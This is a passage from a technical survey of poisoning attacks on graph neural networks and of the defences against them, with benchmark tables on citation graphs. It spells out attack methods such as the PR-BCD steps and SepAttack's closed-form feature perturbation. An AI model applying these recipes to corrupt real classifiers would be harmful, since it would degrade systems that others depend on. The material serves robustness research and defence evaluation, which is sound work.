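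The GraD paper tested poisoning in the grey-box setting, with 10% of nodes labelled and the same linearised surrogate as Metattack. These are the accuracies in per cent of a GCN trained after changes to 5% of the edges:

| Attack | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 81.7 | 84.0 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
| EpoAtk | 77.0 | 81.3 | 66.3 | 82.6 |
| Meta-Self | 75.8 | 76.2 | 60.4 | 75.8 |
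| GraD | 71.4 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 69.5 |

GraD lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 6.3 points more than Meta-Self did. It was also usually stronger against other victim models. On Cora, a GAT had an accuracy of 74.1% after GraD and 77.5% after Meta-Self. On Citeseer, however, the two attacks were almost equal against a GAT (60.1% and 60.3%), and Meta-Self was stronger against GraphSAGE on PolBlogs.

Other researchers have found a smaller advantage. When Yoon and colleagues ran both attacks, GraD was ahead of Metattack by about 1.5 points on PolBlogs and by at most about half a point on Cora-ML. A better loss helps, but how much depends heavily on the set-up.

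The paper does not make clear whether GraD differentiates through training. Read literally, its equations describe retraining the surrogate after each flip and taking the gradient at the trained weights without unrolling, which leaves only the direct term. But the paper uses the same equations for earlier attacks, including Metattack, which does unroll training. GraD also took 200 seconds on Cora, almost as long as Meta-Self's 210, although skipping the backward pass through training should save a good deal of time. Its changes were also concentrated around labelled nodes, as Metattack's are, whereas those made by Li and colleagues' version with constant weights and pseudo-labels mostly were not. The released program probably uses meta-gradients, and if so, the comparison with Meta-Self isolates the effect of the loss fairly well.

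### Checking the gradient before acting on it

*Exploratory adversarial attacks on graph neural networks* (2020) introduced EpoAtk to deal with errors in the gradient itself. EpoAtk generates candidate changes, evaluates them and recombines them, rather than automatically taking the edge with the largest gradient. In a later journal version, *Exploratory adversarial attacks on graph neural networks for semi-supervised node classification*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues say they distrust gradients because edges are discrete, the same reason Zügner and colleagues had.

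Both versions report that EpoAtk significantly outperforms earlier attacks. In the GraD paper's grey-box poisoning tests, however, EpoAtk did less damage than Meta-Self on all four graphs and took five times as long on Cora (1,057 seconds). The GraD paper describes EpoAtk as a white-box attack that had to be moved to the grey-box setting, so these tests did not use the setting it was designed for.

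The other attack is AtkSE, by Liu and colleagues, which averages gradients over fractional edges and over iterations, as described earlier. Its third correction, called semantic invariance, addresses the surrogate's lack of robustness in what they call the graph's semantic space.

### Searching a graph without storing every pair

The number of node pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. PubMed has 194 million pairs, and a citation graph with 170,000 papers has more than 14 billion. Geisler and colleagues estimate that an attack on PubMed using the full adjacency matrix needs around 20 GB of memory.

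Yet almost all of those pairs end up unchanged, and an unchanged pair needs no storage. Geisler and colleagues used this in an attack called PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), which works as follows:

1. Draw a block of $b$ pairs at random and give each a flip value of 0.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, take a step and project the values onto the budget.
3. Discard the pairs whose value is 0 and draw new ones in their place. If more than half of the block has a positive value, discard the half with the lowest values.
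4. After a set number of rounds, stop drawing new pairs, refine the remaining values with smaller steps and sample a graph.

The search uses memory proportional to $b$, whatever the size of the graph, but it leaves out most pairs of a large graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* uses blocks of 3 million pairs and 400 rounds on the arXiv citation graph, which has about 170,000 nodes. Even if every round replaced the whole block, the search would cover at most about 8% of the pairs. The attack can still work well because many different edges do similar harm. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD did about as well as PGD on the full matrix over a wide range of block sizes, though block size mattered more on larger graphs.

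They ran global attacks on graphs of up to 2.5 million nodes, with the model weights held fixed. They state that the method can also be used for poisoning, but that is not the subject of their study.

Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023) tested block-wise steps for poisoning in *Poisoning × Evasion*, taking the steps along the meta-gradient as in Meta-PGD. With 5% of edges changed, a GCN's accuracy fell from 78% to 46% on Cora, from 68% to 40% on Citeseer and from 78% to 12% on PubMed. PubMed has three classes, so 12% is far worse than random guessing. The paper does not test this attack on any graph larger than PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes.

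The small number of labelled nodes explains much of the collapse on PubMed. Erdogan and colleagues labelled 20 nodes per class, which makes 60 on PubMed and 140 on Cora. A 5% budget allows about 2,200 changes on PubMed, or 37 per labelled node, compared with about two per labelled node on Cora. They too attribute the damage to the small share of labelled nodes. A larger graph with the same number of labelled nodes is therefore no safer, because the budget grows with the number of edges.

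The damage also depended on the test nodes being present during training. When Erdogan and colleagues added them only afterwards, poisoning lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 75% to 68%. They also let an attacker use half the budget before training and half after, which lowered accuracy on PubMed to 3%.

### A closed-form attack on features

The attacks described so far all use gradients. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives an attack called SepAttack that needs only a single matrix decomposition. SepAttack changes node features but not edges, so it is not a direct alternative to Metattack.

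They start from a GCN with $L$ layers and no ReLU. Adding $\Delta X$ to the features then changes the logits by $\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W$, where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices. The attacker makes this change as large as possible subject to $\|\Delta X\|_F^2\le\gamma$, a limit on the sum of the squared feature changes. A solution is

$$\Delta X^\star=\sqrt{\gamma}\;v_1w_1^{\top},\qquad v_1=\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\|\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\|_2}.$$

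The vector $w_1$ is the combination of features to which the weights respond most strongly. The vector $v_1$ scales the change at each node in proportion to $\sqrt{\tilde d}$, the square root of the node's degree counting the self-loop, so a node with 15 neighbours gets twice as large a change as a node with three. Under the separation principle, the best attack is the product of $v_1$, which depends only on the graph, and $w_1$, which depends only on the weights.

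The reason is short. Averaging over neighbours shrinks most patterns of change across the nodes, and it can't enlarge any, because the largest eigenvalue of $\hat A$ is 1. The pattern $\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1$ passes through unchanged:

$$\hat A\,\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde D\,\mathbf 1=\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1.$$

An attacker therefore loses nothing to the averaging, at any depth, by using this pattern.

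The paper's main comparison uses a version for single target nodes. The table gives the share of targets misclassified after changing five features of the target, and the time per target:

| Attack | Cora | Time | Citeseer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 23.0% | 5 ms | 19.5% | 12 ms |
| Nettack | 19.5% | 352 ms | 10.5% | 417 ms |
| IG-Attack | 13.0% | 154 s | 6.0% | 524 s |

IG-Attack scores changes using gradients averaged along a path. SepAttack was the strongest attack at every budget from one to five features, and by far the fastest. However, its lead over Nettack on Cora was only seven more successes in 200 attempts (40 targets over five runs).

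PGD, which uses gradients, still did better than SepAttack in some tests against whole graphs. On Cora-ML, PGD with 40 steps lowered a GCN's accuracy by 76.2 points, while SepAttack lowered it by 57.4. On PubMed, the
figures were 64.1 and 43.7. SepAttack did better on three small graphs of university web pages, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes.

An overview table in the paper lists Metattack as a grey-box poisoning attack on edges and SepAttack as a white-box attack on features that works before or after training. But the theorem takes the trained weights as given, so it doesn't cover how retraining would change the model. The main experiments don't include Metattack. Mafi and colleagues leave edge changes as an open problem, which is harder because changing an edge changes $\hat A$, and the output depends on a power of $\hat A$. They also note that on graphs with binary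 features the attack transfers poorly to other models, keeping only 21% to 69% of its effect. Their suggestion that the principle explains a degree bias reported in GraD looks mistaken, since that bias concerns confidence rather than degree.

### Why the published scores don't form a ranking

Four papers report results for Metattack on Citeseer with 10% of the nodes labelled and a 5% budget. After the attack, the GCN's accuracy was 60.4% in the GraD paper, 65.4% in the 2019 paper, 65.9% in the tests by Yoon and colleagues and 71.1% in those by Li and colleagues. The lowest and highest results differ by almost 11 points, more than twice GraD's lead over Meta-Self on the same graph.

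Several differences in set-up contribute to such gaps:

- **The graph.** The GraD paper's Citeseer has 3,312 nodes, some of them without any edges. Zügner and Günnemann kept only the largest connected component, with 2,110.
- **The labels.** On PubMed, the 2019 attack cost a GCN 2.6 points and the attack by Erdogan and colleagues cost it 66, both with 5% of edges changed. Besides using different methods, the first test labelled 10% of the nodes and the second 0.3%. The first also had to damage nine times as many test nodes.
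- **The victim's settings.** Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned their GCN to be more robust at the same clean accuracy, so an attack looks weaker against it than against a GCN with default settings.
- **The attack's settings.** They also found that training Metattack's surrogate with Adam, a popular optimiser, can make the attack weaker than plain gradient descent does. A baseline can lose several points to a choice like this.
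- **The constraints.** Many later attacks have only a budget, without Metattack's other limits on the graph.
- **The attacker's knowledge.** Some attackers know the victim's architecture or weights, and others have only a surrogate.

Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems if the attacks share a surrogate, a split and a victim. Even then, the size of the gap may differ in another paper. GraD's lead on PolBlogs was 6.3 points in its own paper but about 1.5 in tests by Yoon and colleagues.

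## Tests of defences, with ready-made and with tailored attacks

The results so far come mostly from models with no protection against false edges. Researchers have proposed dozens of models meant to keep their accuracy on a poisoned graph, many of them based on studies of how attacks change a graph. Jin and colleagues compared clean graphs with graphs that Metattack had poisoned and found differences that a defence can use. With a 5% budget on Cora, 226 of the 253 changes were insertions, and most inserted edges joined nodes with very dissimilar features. The rank of the adjacency matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) rose from 2,192 to 2,263. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other, fell from 0.238 to 0.223.

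### Four defences

Jaccard-GCN (2019) removes every edge whose two nodes have a Jaccard similarity below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. In a citation graph, the Jaccard similarity of two papers is the number of words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one. If each paper uses 20 words of the vocabulary and they share five, the similarity is 5/35, or about 0.14. The defence helps if the attacker mostly inserts edges between dissimilar nodes. It can't restore deleted edges, and it also removes real citations between papers that use different words. PolBlogs has no node features, so the method doesn't apply there.

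SVD-GCN (2020) uses only the graph. A singular value decomposition writes the adjacency matrix as a weighted sum of simple patterns:

$$A=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

The defence keeps only the terms with the largest weights $\sigma_i$, the singular values, and replaces $A$ with this low-rank approximation as the GCN's input. Large, densely linked groups of nodes produce large singular values. For example, twenty nodes all linked to one another have a largest singular value of 19, while an edge between two nodes with no other neighbours adds only two singular values of 1. The defence's inventors had observed that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values. Jin and colleagues report that keeping the top ten is enough to defend against Nettack.

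Both methods clean the graph before training starts, so they can remove useful edges without any feedback from the classifier. Pro-GNN (2020), which Jin developed with other colleagues, learns the cleaned graph and the classifier together. It alternates between training the GNN on the current graph and adjusting the edge weights. The loss for the edge weights includes the classification loss and the distance from the original graph. Three further terms, based on properties of poisoned graphs, favour a sparse graph, a low rank and similar features at the two ends of an edge. Pro-GNN is slow to train, mainly because of the low-rank term.

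GNNGuard (2020) changes how the network averages over neighbours. In each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between a node and each neighbour, gives dissimilar neighbours less weight, and drops the edge if the similarity is very low. It also smooths these weights from one layer to the next. Like Jaccard-GCN, it depends on false edges joining dissimilar nodes, but it repeats the comparison in every layer.

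### The usual test

To test a defence, researchers usually run Metattack against a plain, linearised GCN, save the poisoned graph and train the defence on it. They often don't need to run the attack themselves, because Jin and colleagues' software library, DeepRobust, includes graphs that Metattack has already poisoned. These ready-made graphs save a lot of computation and let different studies use the same edges.

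Jin and colleagues used the library to test several defences, with 10% of the nodes labelled and five runs per setting. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Budget | Cora: GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN | Citeseer: GCN | Jaccard-GCN | SVD-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.1 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 74.5 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
| 5% | 76.7 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| 10% | 65.6 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 67.6 |
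| 15% | 54.9 | 72.7 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 72.8 | 63.9 |
| 20% | 48.7 | 69.2 | 55.9 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 56.9 |
| 25% | 38.4 | 64.6 | 45.9 | 44.3 | 72.5 | 45.3 |

On Citeseer, Jaccard-GCN lost only 2.3 points at a 25% budget, while the GCN lost 30. SVD-GCN did much worse. It was four to five points below the GCN on the clean graphs, and only one point above it on Citeseer at 25%. On PolBlogs, SVD-GCN was nearly nine points above the GCN at a 5% budget but no better than it from 10% onwards.

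Pro-GNN also looked strong in this kind of test. *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the following accuracies, first for a GCN and then for Pro-GNN. The attack was Meta-Self, except on PubMed, where it was the weaker A-Meta-Self.

| Budget | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 / 83.0 | 72.0 / 73.3 | 95.7 / 93.2 | 87.2 / 87.3 |
| 5% | 76.6 / 82.3 | 70.9 / 72.9 | 73.1 / 93.3 | 83.1 / 87.3 |
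| 10% | 70.4 / 79.0 | 67.6 / 72.5 | 70.7 / 89.4 | 81.2 / 87.3 |
| 15% | 65.1 / 76.4 | 64.5 / 72.0 | 65.0 / 86.0 | 78.7 / 87.2 |
| 20% | 59.6 / 73.3 | 62.0 / 70.0 | 51.3 / 79.6 | 77.4 / 87.2 |
| 25% | 47.5 / 69.7 | 56.9 / 69.0 | 49.2 / 63.2 | 75.5 / 86.8 |

The GCN results differ by up to 13 points between the two tables, so Pro-GNN's results aren't directly comparable with Jaccard-GCN's. In the second table, Pro-GNN's advantage at a 5% budget was 5.7 points on Cora and 20 on PolBlogs.

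Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020) tested another defence in the same way. In *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks*, they trained a GCN together with a second network that sees only the node features. The second network learns to imitate the GCN, with more weight on the nodes where the GCN is confident. (The printed formula gives these nodes less weight, presumably because of a sign error.) The second network alone makes the final predictions, so changing edges after training has no effect on them. On Metattack graphs generated with DeepRobust, with budgets of 1% to 10%, they report accuracies three to five points above those of the other models they tested.

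All these scores have the same weakness. Metattack chose the edges to hurt a GCN that would use every one of them, but Jaccard-GCN deletes many of them before training, so far fewer of the attack's changes reach the classifier than the nominal budget allows. An attacker who knew about the filter would use the budget on edges that pass it. The test mainly shows that Jaccard-GCN removes the kind of edge it was designed to remove, which Metattack tends to insert.

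Results at the larger budgets are also hard to interpret. In both tables, from a 10% budget onwards, the GCN was less accurate on Citeseer than the 2019 logistic regression, which used only the words. Beating a GCN at a 25% budget is therefore weak evidence for a defence, because an operator could do the same by ignoring the citations.

### RGDM: adding clean nodes to a poisoned graph

RGDM, the Robust Graph Diffusion Model, adds synthetic labelled nodes to the attacked graph. Wang and colleagues build it from an autoencoder, which compresses data into short vectors and reconstructs the data from them, and a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. The method works as follows:

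1. Train the autoencoder on the attacked graph, so that each node's vector describes its features and neighbourhood. A learned mask leaves out edges that look unreliable, and a penalty pushes the vectors towards low rank.
2. Train the diffusion model on the vectors of the labelled nodes, so that it can generate new vectors for any chosen class.
3. Decode each new vector into node features and edges to existing nodes. The decoder predicts which clusters of nodes the new node connects to, and then which nodes within those clusters.
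4. Add the new nodes and their labels to the attacked graph, and train an ordinary classifier on the result.

All the attacker's edges stay in the graph. On Citeseer with a 25% budget, adding 785 synthetic edges lowers the share of altered edges to 20.6% only by enlarging the graph. The main benefit should come from the added labelled nodes, whose edges are less likely to be false. This could help against Metattack in particular, because it concentrates on the existing labelled nodes.

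These are the accuracies without and with RGDM at a 25% budget. Without RGDM, SG-GSR, a more recent robust classifier, had the highest accuracy of the three.

| Classifier | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47.5 / 61.4 | 56.9 / 62.8 | 49.2 / 56.5 | 75.5 / 81.5 |
| Pro-GNN | 69.7 / 72.3 | 69.0 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 66.9 | 86.8 / 87.6 |
| SG-GSR | 77.8 / 79.1 | 72.7 / 75.3 | 87.8 / 88.8 | 87.2 / 88.6 |

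RGDM helped a plain GCN most, by up to 13.9 points on Cora. At smaller budgets of 5% and 10%, the gains on Cora were 3.6 and 6.3 points. SG-GSR gained only 1.0 to 2.6 points, which Wang and colleagues call modest.

Some of this improvement is unrelated to attacks, because RGDM also raised accuracy on clean graphs, by 0.4 to 1.7 points for a GCN and 0.2 to 2.6 points for SG-GSR. On PubMed, it raised SG-GSR's accuracy by 2.6 points on the clean graph and 1.4 on the poisoned one, so that result shows no sign of added protection. In the other cases, the gains were larger on poisoned graphs than on clean ones.

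The mask contributes to the result. DoG, another method for generating nodes, reproduces the observed edges, including false ones, and lowered SG-GSR's accuracy on the poisoned Cora graph from 77.8% to 75.6%. Removing the part of RGDM's loss that uses the mask lowered a GCN's accuracy by 3.2 to 4.7 points, while removing the low-rank penalty lowered it by 0.7 to 2.5 points.

The spread between runs is harder to judge because, in the detailed results for Metattack, all 24 standard deviations for a GCN with RGDM are identical to those for RGCN, a different defence. This is presumably a copying mistake. Wang and colleagues separately measured the gain from adding RGDM to SG-GSR, using the same poisoned graphs with and without RGDM. The standard deviations of these gains were 0.3 to 0.4 points, so the gains look small but real.

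Wang and colleagues also tested RGDM against attacks tailored to it. The attacker had full knowledge of RGDM and SG-GSR and could change edges in the enlarged graph, including those of the synthetic nodes. It made as many changes as in a 25% attack on the original graph. A second version also passed gradients through the mask. On Cora, accuracy with RGDM was 77.8% after the first version and 76.9% after the second, compared with 79.1% under ordinary Metattack. On the other graphs, the second version lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 2.9 points more than ordinary Metattack did.

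These small losses may be weak evidence of robustness, because there is reason to doubt that the attacks fitted the defence well. An attack tailored to RGDM should reduce its advantage over SG-GSR alone, but the advantage grew on all four graphs. On Cora, it rose from 1.3 points to 3.0 with the first version of the attack and to 2.4 with the second. The first version also changed the graph after RGDM had generated its nodes, so it didn't test whether an attacker could corrupt the generator. Wang and colleagues say that tests at one fixed budget don't establish immunity to every adaptive attack.

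### Attacking the defences directly

In 2022, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by Mujkanovic and colleagues, greatly strengthened the doubts about ready-made graphs. The paper found that almost no one working on graphs had tested new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. Researchers on images have expected such tests since Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images and Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied.

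They surveyed 49 defences from major conferences and journals, and sorted them by whether they improve the graph, the training or the architecture. From the smaller categories within this scheme they usually took the most cited method, and they settled on all seven before running any experiments. They left out adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples. Besides the four defences above, they chose:

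- RGCN, which represents node features as probability distributions and gives less weight to those with a high variance.
- GRAND, which trains on many randomly altered copies of the features and rewards consistent predictions.
- Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median, so that a few extreme neighbours have less influence.

The tests used Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five random splits into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. Most of the defences were too slow for larger graphs. The tests included global and targeted attacks on each defence, both before and after training. Global attacks had budgets of up to 15% of the edges. Targeted attacks were aimed at 120 nodes of varying degree per split, with budgets of up to twice the target's degree.

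The attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and every defensive step, and was limited only by the budget. For global poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues used Metattack and Meta-PGD, computing the meta-gradient through the defence's training where possible. They also reused graphs from attacks on trained models. If part of a defence blocked useful gradients, they replaced or removed it while searching for edges to change, but always tested the changed graph on the complete defence.

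Many of the defences did poorly with their published settings, so to test them fairly the researchers tuned them, and the ordinary GCN, to be more robust without losing clean accuracy.

### One curve from many attacks

No single attack is the strongest against every model or at every budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore ran several attacks against each defence and also tested it on the altered graphs that had worked best against the other defences. They took the lowest accuracy at each budget and call the resulting curve an envelope. The curve never rises as the budget grows, because an attacker can use less than the full budget and results from smaller budgets therefore count at larger ones.

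To compare whole curves, they calculate the area underneath. For global attacks, this raises the question of where to stop, because accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows. Their answer is to stop where the operator would do better to discard the graph. They train a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that sees only the node features, and measure the area between its accuracy and the envelope:

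$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c)=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy on the envelope at budget $b$, $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two accuracies are equal. RAUC stands for relative area under the curve, which the paper rescales so that the MLP scores 0% and a model with perfect accuracy at every budget scores 100%.

Suppose the MLP has an accuracy of 64%. One model starts at 84% and falls in a straight line to 64% at a budget of 10%. Before rescaling, its area is half of 20 times 10, or 100. Another model starts at 82% but reaches 64% only at a budget of 15%, so its area is half of 18 times 15, or 135. The second model scores higher, although it is slightly less accurate on the clean graph. A defence that became robust by giving up most of its advantage over the MLP would score badly.

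The measure ignores the right-hand end of tables like those above, where a defence beats a badly damaged GCN but loses to a classifier that doesn't use the graph. However, the area could hide a sharp drop at a particular budget that an operator may care about. Mujkanovic and colleagues also report results at fixed budgets.

### What the tailored attacks found

For comparison, Mujkanovic and colleagues tested each defence on graphs produced by attacks on an ordinary GCN. For global attacks, they used the graph that did the most damage to the GCN at each budget, which makes the comparison somewhat tougher than the usual test with Metattack alone. Even so, the adaptive attacks lowered the area under the curve by a further 40% on average, in relative terms (for example, from 50% to 30%). The reduction was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

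Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN under global attack. Most of the others made no meaningful difference. GRAND and the softened-median approach kept some of their advantage in some settings, though less than their original papers reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but not as well on Cora-ML, so even a real gain may depend on the graph. The study used only two citation networks, which is too few to tell which result is more typical.

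The most extreme case was SVD-GCN, whose accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% at a budget of 2%, or about 160 edges. In Jin and colleagues' test with ready-made graphs, it had kept 75.7% accuracy on the other version of Cora at a 5% budget. An attack designed without regard to the defence, such as Nettack, uses much of its budget on edges that the low-rank approximation removes. But false edges that fit the broad structure the approximation keeps still reach the GCN. The fixed attacks weren't designed to find such edges, so the earlier tests barely exposed this weakness.

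SVD-GCN's inventors had also designed an adaptive attack against it. The attack damaged the defence, but far less than the 2022 attack did, even though it could use fractional edges, which the later study didn't allow. A weak adaptive attack can therefore also give a false sense of security. A first working attack took about half an hour to develop for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

The tailored attacks also made different kinds of changes. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. This fits GNNGuard's design, which gives less weight to suspicious neighbours but can't restore missing ones. Metattack graphs contain relatively few deletions at small budgets, so they hardly test whether a defence withstands them.

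Mujkanovic and colleagues saw no trade-off between accuracy on the clean graph and robustness. On Cora-ML, the more accurate models tended to have a higher RAUC. They caution that stronger future defences might still have to trade one for the other.

### What ready-made attacks are still good for

A transferred attack can still show how a model would do against a realistic opponent, since real attackers rarely know everything about the model and the data. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transferred attacks matter for security for this reason. A bank that keeps its fraud detector secret may care more about an attack on a standard GCN than about one that uses the detector's exact weights. But a good result against transferred attacks depends partly on the attacker's ignorance, so it is a weak reason to trust a defence whose code is public.

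The study also tested how well attacks designed for one defence work against others. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model did more damage to it than any single attack designed for another. However, graphs designed against Pro-GNN often worked well against other models, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published their poisoned graphs as a first test for new defences. If one of these graphs wipes out a defence's advantage, nobody needs to design a new attack to show that the defence fails. Passing the test is only weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs made for it.

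The adaptive results have a similar limit. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might lower accuracy further, and Mujkanovic and colleagues urge caution about their own results for this reason. Proving a lower bound requires a certificate. The study is therefore strong evidence against the defences that failed and much weaker evidence for those that held up. The researchers attacked only seven of the 49 defences directly, but they chose those seven before seeing any results, so the other 42 shouldn't be presumed robust.

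### Purification with prompts

Xue, Li and colleagues include both kinds of test in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (August 2026). They propose ProGAP, which learns to recognise false edges on one graph and applies this knowledge to another. They first attack a large clean graph with PGD, so that they know which edges are false, and then train a detector to tell false edges from real ones. The detector combines the output of a GCN with the cosine similarity between the features of the two nodes that an edge connects.

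ProGAP keeps the detector's weights fixed on a new graph. It identifies nodes that are probably vulnerable, either because they and their neighbours have few edges or because they differ from their neighbours. It adds a small learned vector, called a prompt, to the features of these nodes. Each kind of vulnerability has its own prompt, and a node can receive both. The detector then scores all edges, and ProGAP deletes those with low scores and trains a classifier on the rest. ProGAP also uses the classification loss to train the prompts, which adapts the detector to the new graph with little computation.

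The table gives percentage accuracy on clean graphs, after Metattack, and after an adaptive poisoning attack. For the clean and Metattack results, ProGAP's detector was pretrained on PubMed.

| Graph | Model | Clean | Metattack, 25% | Metattack, 50% | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | GCN | 73.2 | 57.5 | 41.2 | 45.6 |
| Citeseer | SVD-GCN | 68.6 | 61.5 | 52.0 | 45.9 |
| Citeseer | ProGAP | 73.2 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
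| Cora-ML | GCN | 83.9 | 60.0 | 38.9 | 64.8 |
| Cora-ML | SVD-GCN | 81.3 | 74.7 | 46.4 | 67.4 |
| Cora-ML | ProGAP | 82.0 | 78.6 | 77.3 | 75.6 |

Against Metattack on these two graphs, ProGAP was 1.6 to 2.0 points more accurate than the best competing defence at a 25% budget, and 4.4 to 4.7 points more accurate at 50%. Removing either half of the detector lowered ProGAP's accuracy by at least six points on Citeseer and ten on Cora-ML, so it needs both the graph structure and the features. Its accuracy barely changed with the budget. But Metattack again generated these graphs without using any information about ProGAP, and a budget of half of all edges is very large.

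ProGAP seems to do almost as well against adaptive attacks. It kept 75.6% on Cora-ML and 67.7% on Citeseer, and beat every other model in the comparison on all four graphs. When the attack came after training, it kept 73.9% and 66.0%. Xue and colleagues conclude that ProGAP is still a robust defence when the attacker has complete information about it.

The test doesn't meet the 2022 standard, though. Xue and colleagues name one adaptive attack, a greedy gradient method that they credit to Mujkanovic and colleagues, but they don't give its budget or explain how they fitted it to ProGAP. An attack on ProGAP would have to handle edge deletion, which blocks gradients, and prompts that change with the graph. They also don't report an envelope over several attacks, so the result depends on this one attack being close to the strongest available.

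The results for other models suggest that the adaptive attack used to test ProGAP was weak. SVD-GCN kept 67.4% accuracy on Cora-ML, although the 2022 attack had pushed it below 24% at a budget of only 2%. On PubMed, the adaptive attack lowered an unprotected GCN from 84.0% to 82.5%, while ordinary Metattack at a 25% budget had lowered it to 70.5%. Either the adaptive budget was tiny or the attack was poor, so ProGAP's 84.6% accuracy on PubMed is little evidence of its robustness. A convincing test would first reproduce the known failure of SVD-GCN, then run several attacks through ProGAP's own detector and prompts at stated budgets.

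## Tests on models that use language models

In most of the tests so far, a paper's features recorded which words occur in it. More recent classifiers use large language models, in one of two designs. In an LLM-enhanced graph neural network, a language model turns each node's text into a vector, and a GCN or a similar network trains on these vectors and the edges. The language model may also write an explanation or guess a label for the node, which is then used to compute the vector. In a graph-aware language model, the language model itself predicts the class. A small trained network, the projector, converts the node's neighbourhood into vectors that the language model takes as input alongside the words.

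Models with better text features depend less on the edges. Suppose a model averages a paper's features with those of its neighbours, and the paper has two true links and one false link to a paper on another topic. A quarter of the average then comes from the wrong topic. If every vector points clearly to a topic, the three right ones outweigh the wrong one, but if the vectors are noisy, a single wrong neighbour can shift the average to the wrong topic. *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025), a review, also reports that models with better features depend less on structure. The classifier still learns from the poisoned graph, however, and the review reports that accuracy drops significantly when an attack changes many edges.

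Good test results for such models may also overstate their robustness. Metattack computes its changes on a linearised GCN, often with word features, and those changes may be less effective against a victim with different features or a different design.

### Language models as a source of features

The broadest test is *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026). It combines eight sources of features with a GCN, a GAT and GraphSAGE, making 24 models. Two of the sources, TAPE and KEA, use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write explanations or key phrases, which a smaller model converts to vectors. Three others take vectors directly from a large model, such as Meta's LLaMA-2, and the remaining three use smaller models, including Microsoft's E5-Large. All eight rely on language models from 2024 or earlier.

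The tests covered Cora, PubMed and parts of two larger graphs. The first, ogbn-products, links Amazon products that customers buy together. The second, Tape-arxiv23, is a citation network of computer science papers from 2023 or later. The models trained on 10% of the nodes. Three attacks, including Nettack, made one to five changes per target node. Of the three global attacks, Metattack and PGA had budgets of 5% and 20%, and DICE had budgets of 10% and 40%.

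These are the GCN's accuracies in per cent before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges:

| Features | Cora | PubMed | Ogbn-products | Tape-arxiv23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 81.0 / 74.6 | 86.2 / 74.1 | 66.0 / 63.8 | 57.7 / 51.0 |
| TAPE | 81.7 / 78.0 | 93.1 / 84.9 | 85.9 / 84.3 | 74.5 / 71.3 |
| E5-Large | 84.4 / 80.6 | 93.1 / 84.7 | 85.0 / 83.2 | 73.1 / 70.0 |
| LLaMA-2 | 81.6 / 77.4 | 87.9 / 73.1 | 83.7 / 81.8 | 71.5 / 64.8 |

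Ma and colleagues report a relative improvement of 39.78% over the baseline on Tape-arxiv23. TAPE led by 20.3 percentage points after the attack, but it already led by 16.8 points before it. On Ogbn-products, the lead was 19.9 points before the attack and 20.5 after. Most of the lead in these two comparisons therefore comes from a more accurate classifier rather than greater robustness.

The losses were usually smaller too. With a GCN, the new features lost fewer points than the word-based ones in 25 of the 32 combinations of feature source and graph. The exceptions include LLaMA-2 features on PubMed, which lost 14.8 points, compared with 12.1 for word-based features, and ended up less accurate.

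The attack in this study was surprisingly weak. On Cora it lowered the ordinary GCN's accuracy by 6.4 points, whereas Metattack with the same 20% budget lowered it by at least 24 in the tests of defences described earlier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used a 20% budget in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*. On Cora and PubMed, an ordinary GCN's accuracy fell by 35.5% on average, and that of six models with language-model features fell by 23.1%. Models with these features therefore keep an advantage under a stronger attack, but they still lose about two-thirds as much accuracy as the GCN. Limited memory might explain the weak attack on PubMed, since Ma and colleagues used one consumer graphics card, which is far too small for the full meta-gradient there, but it wouldn't explain the result on Cora.

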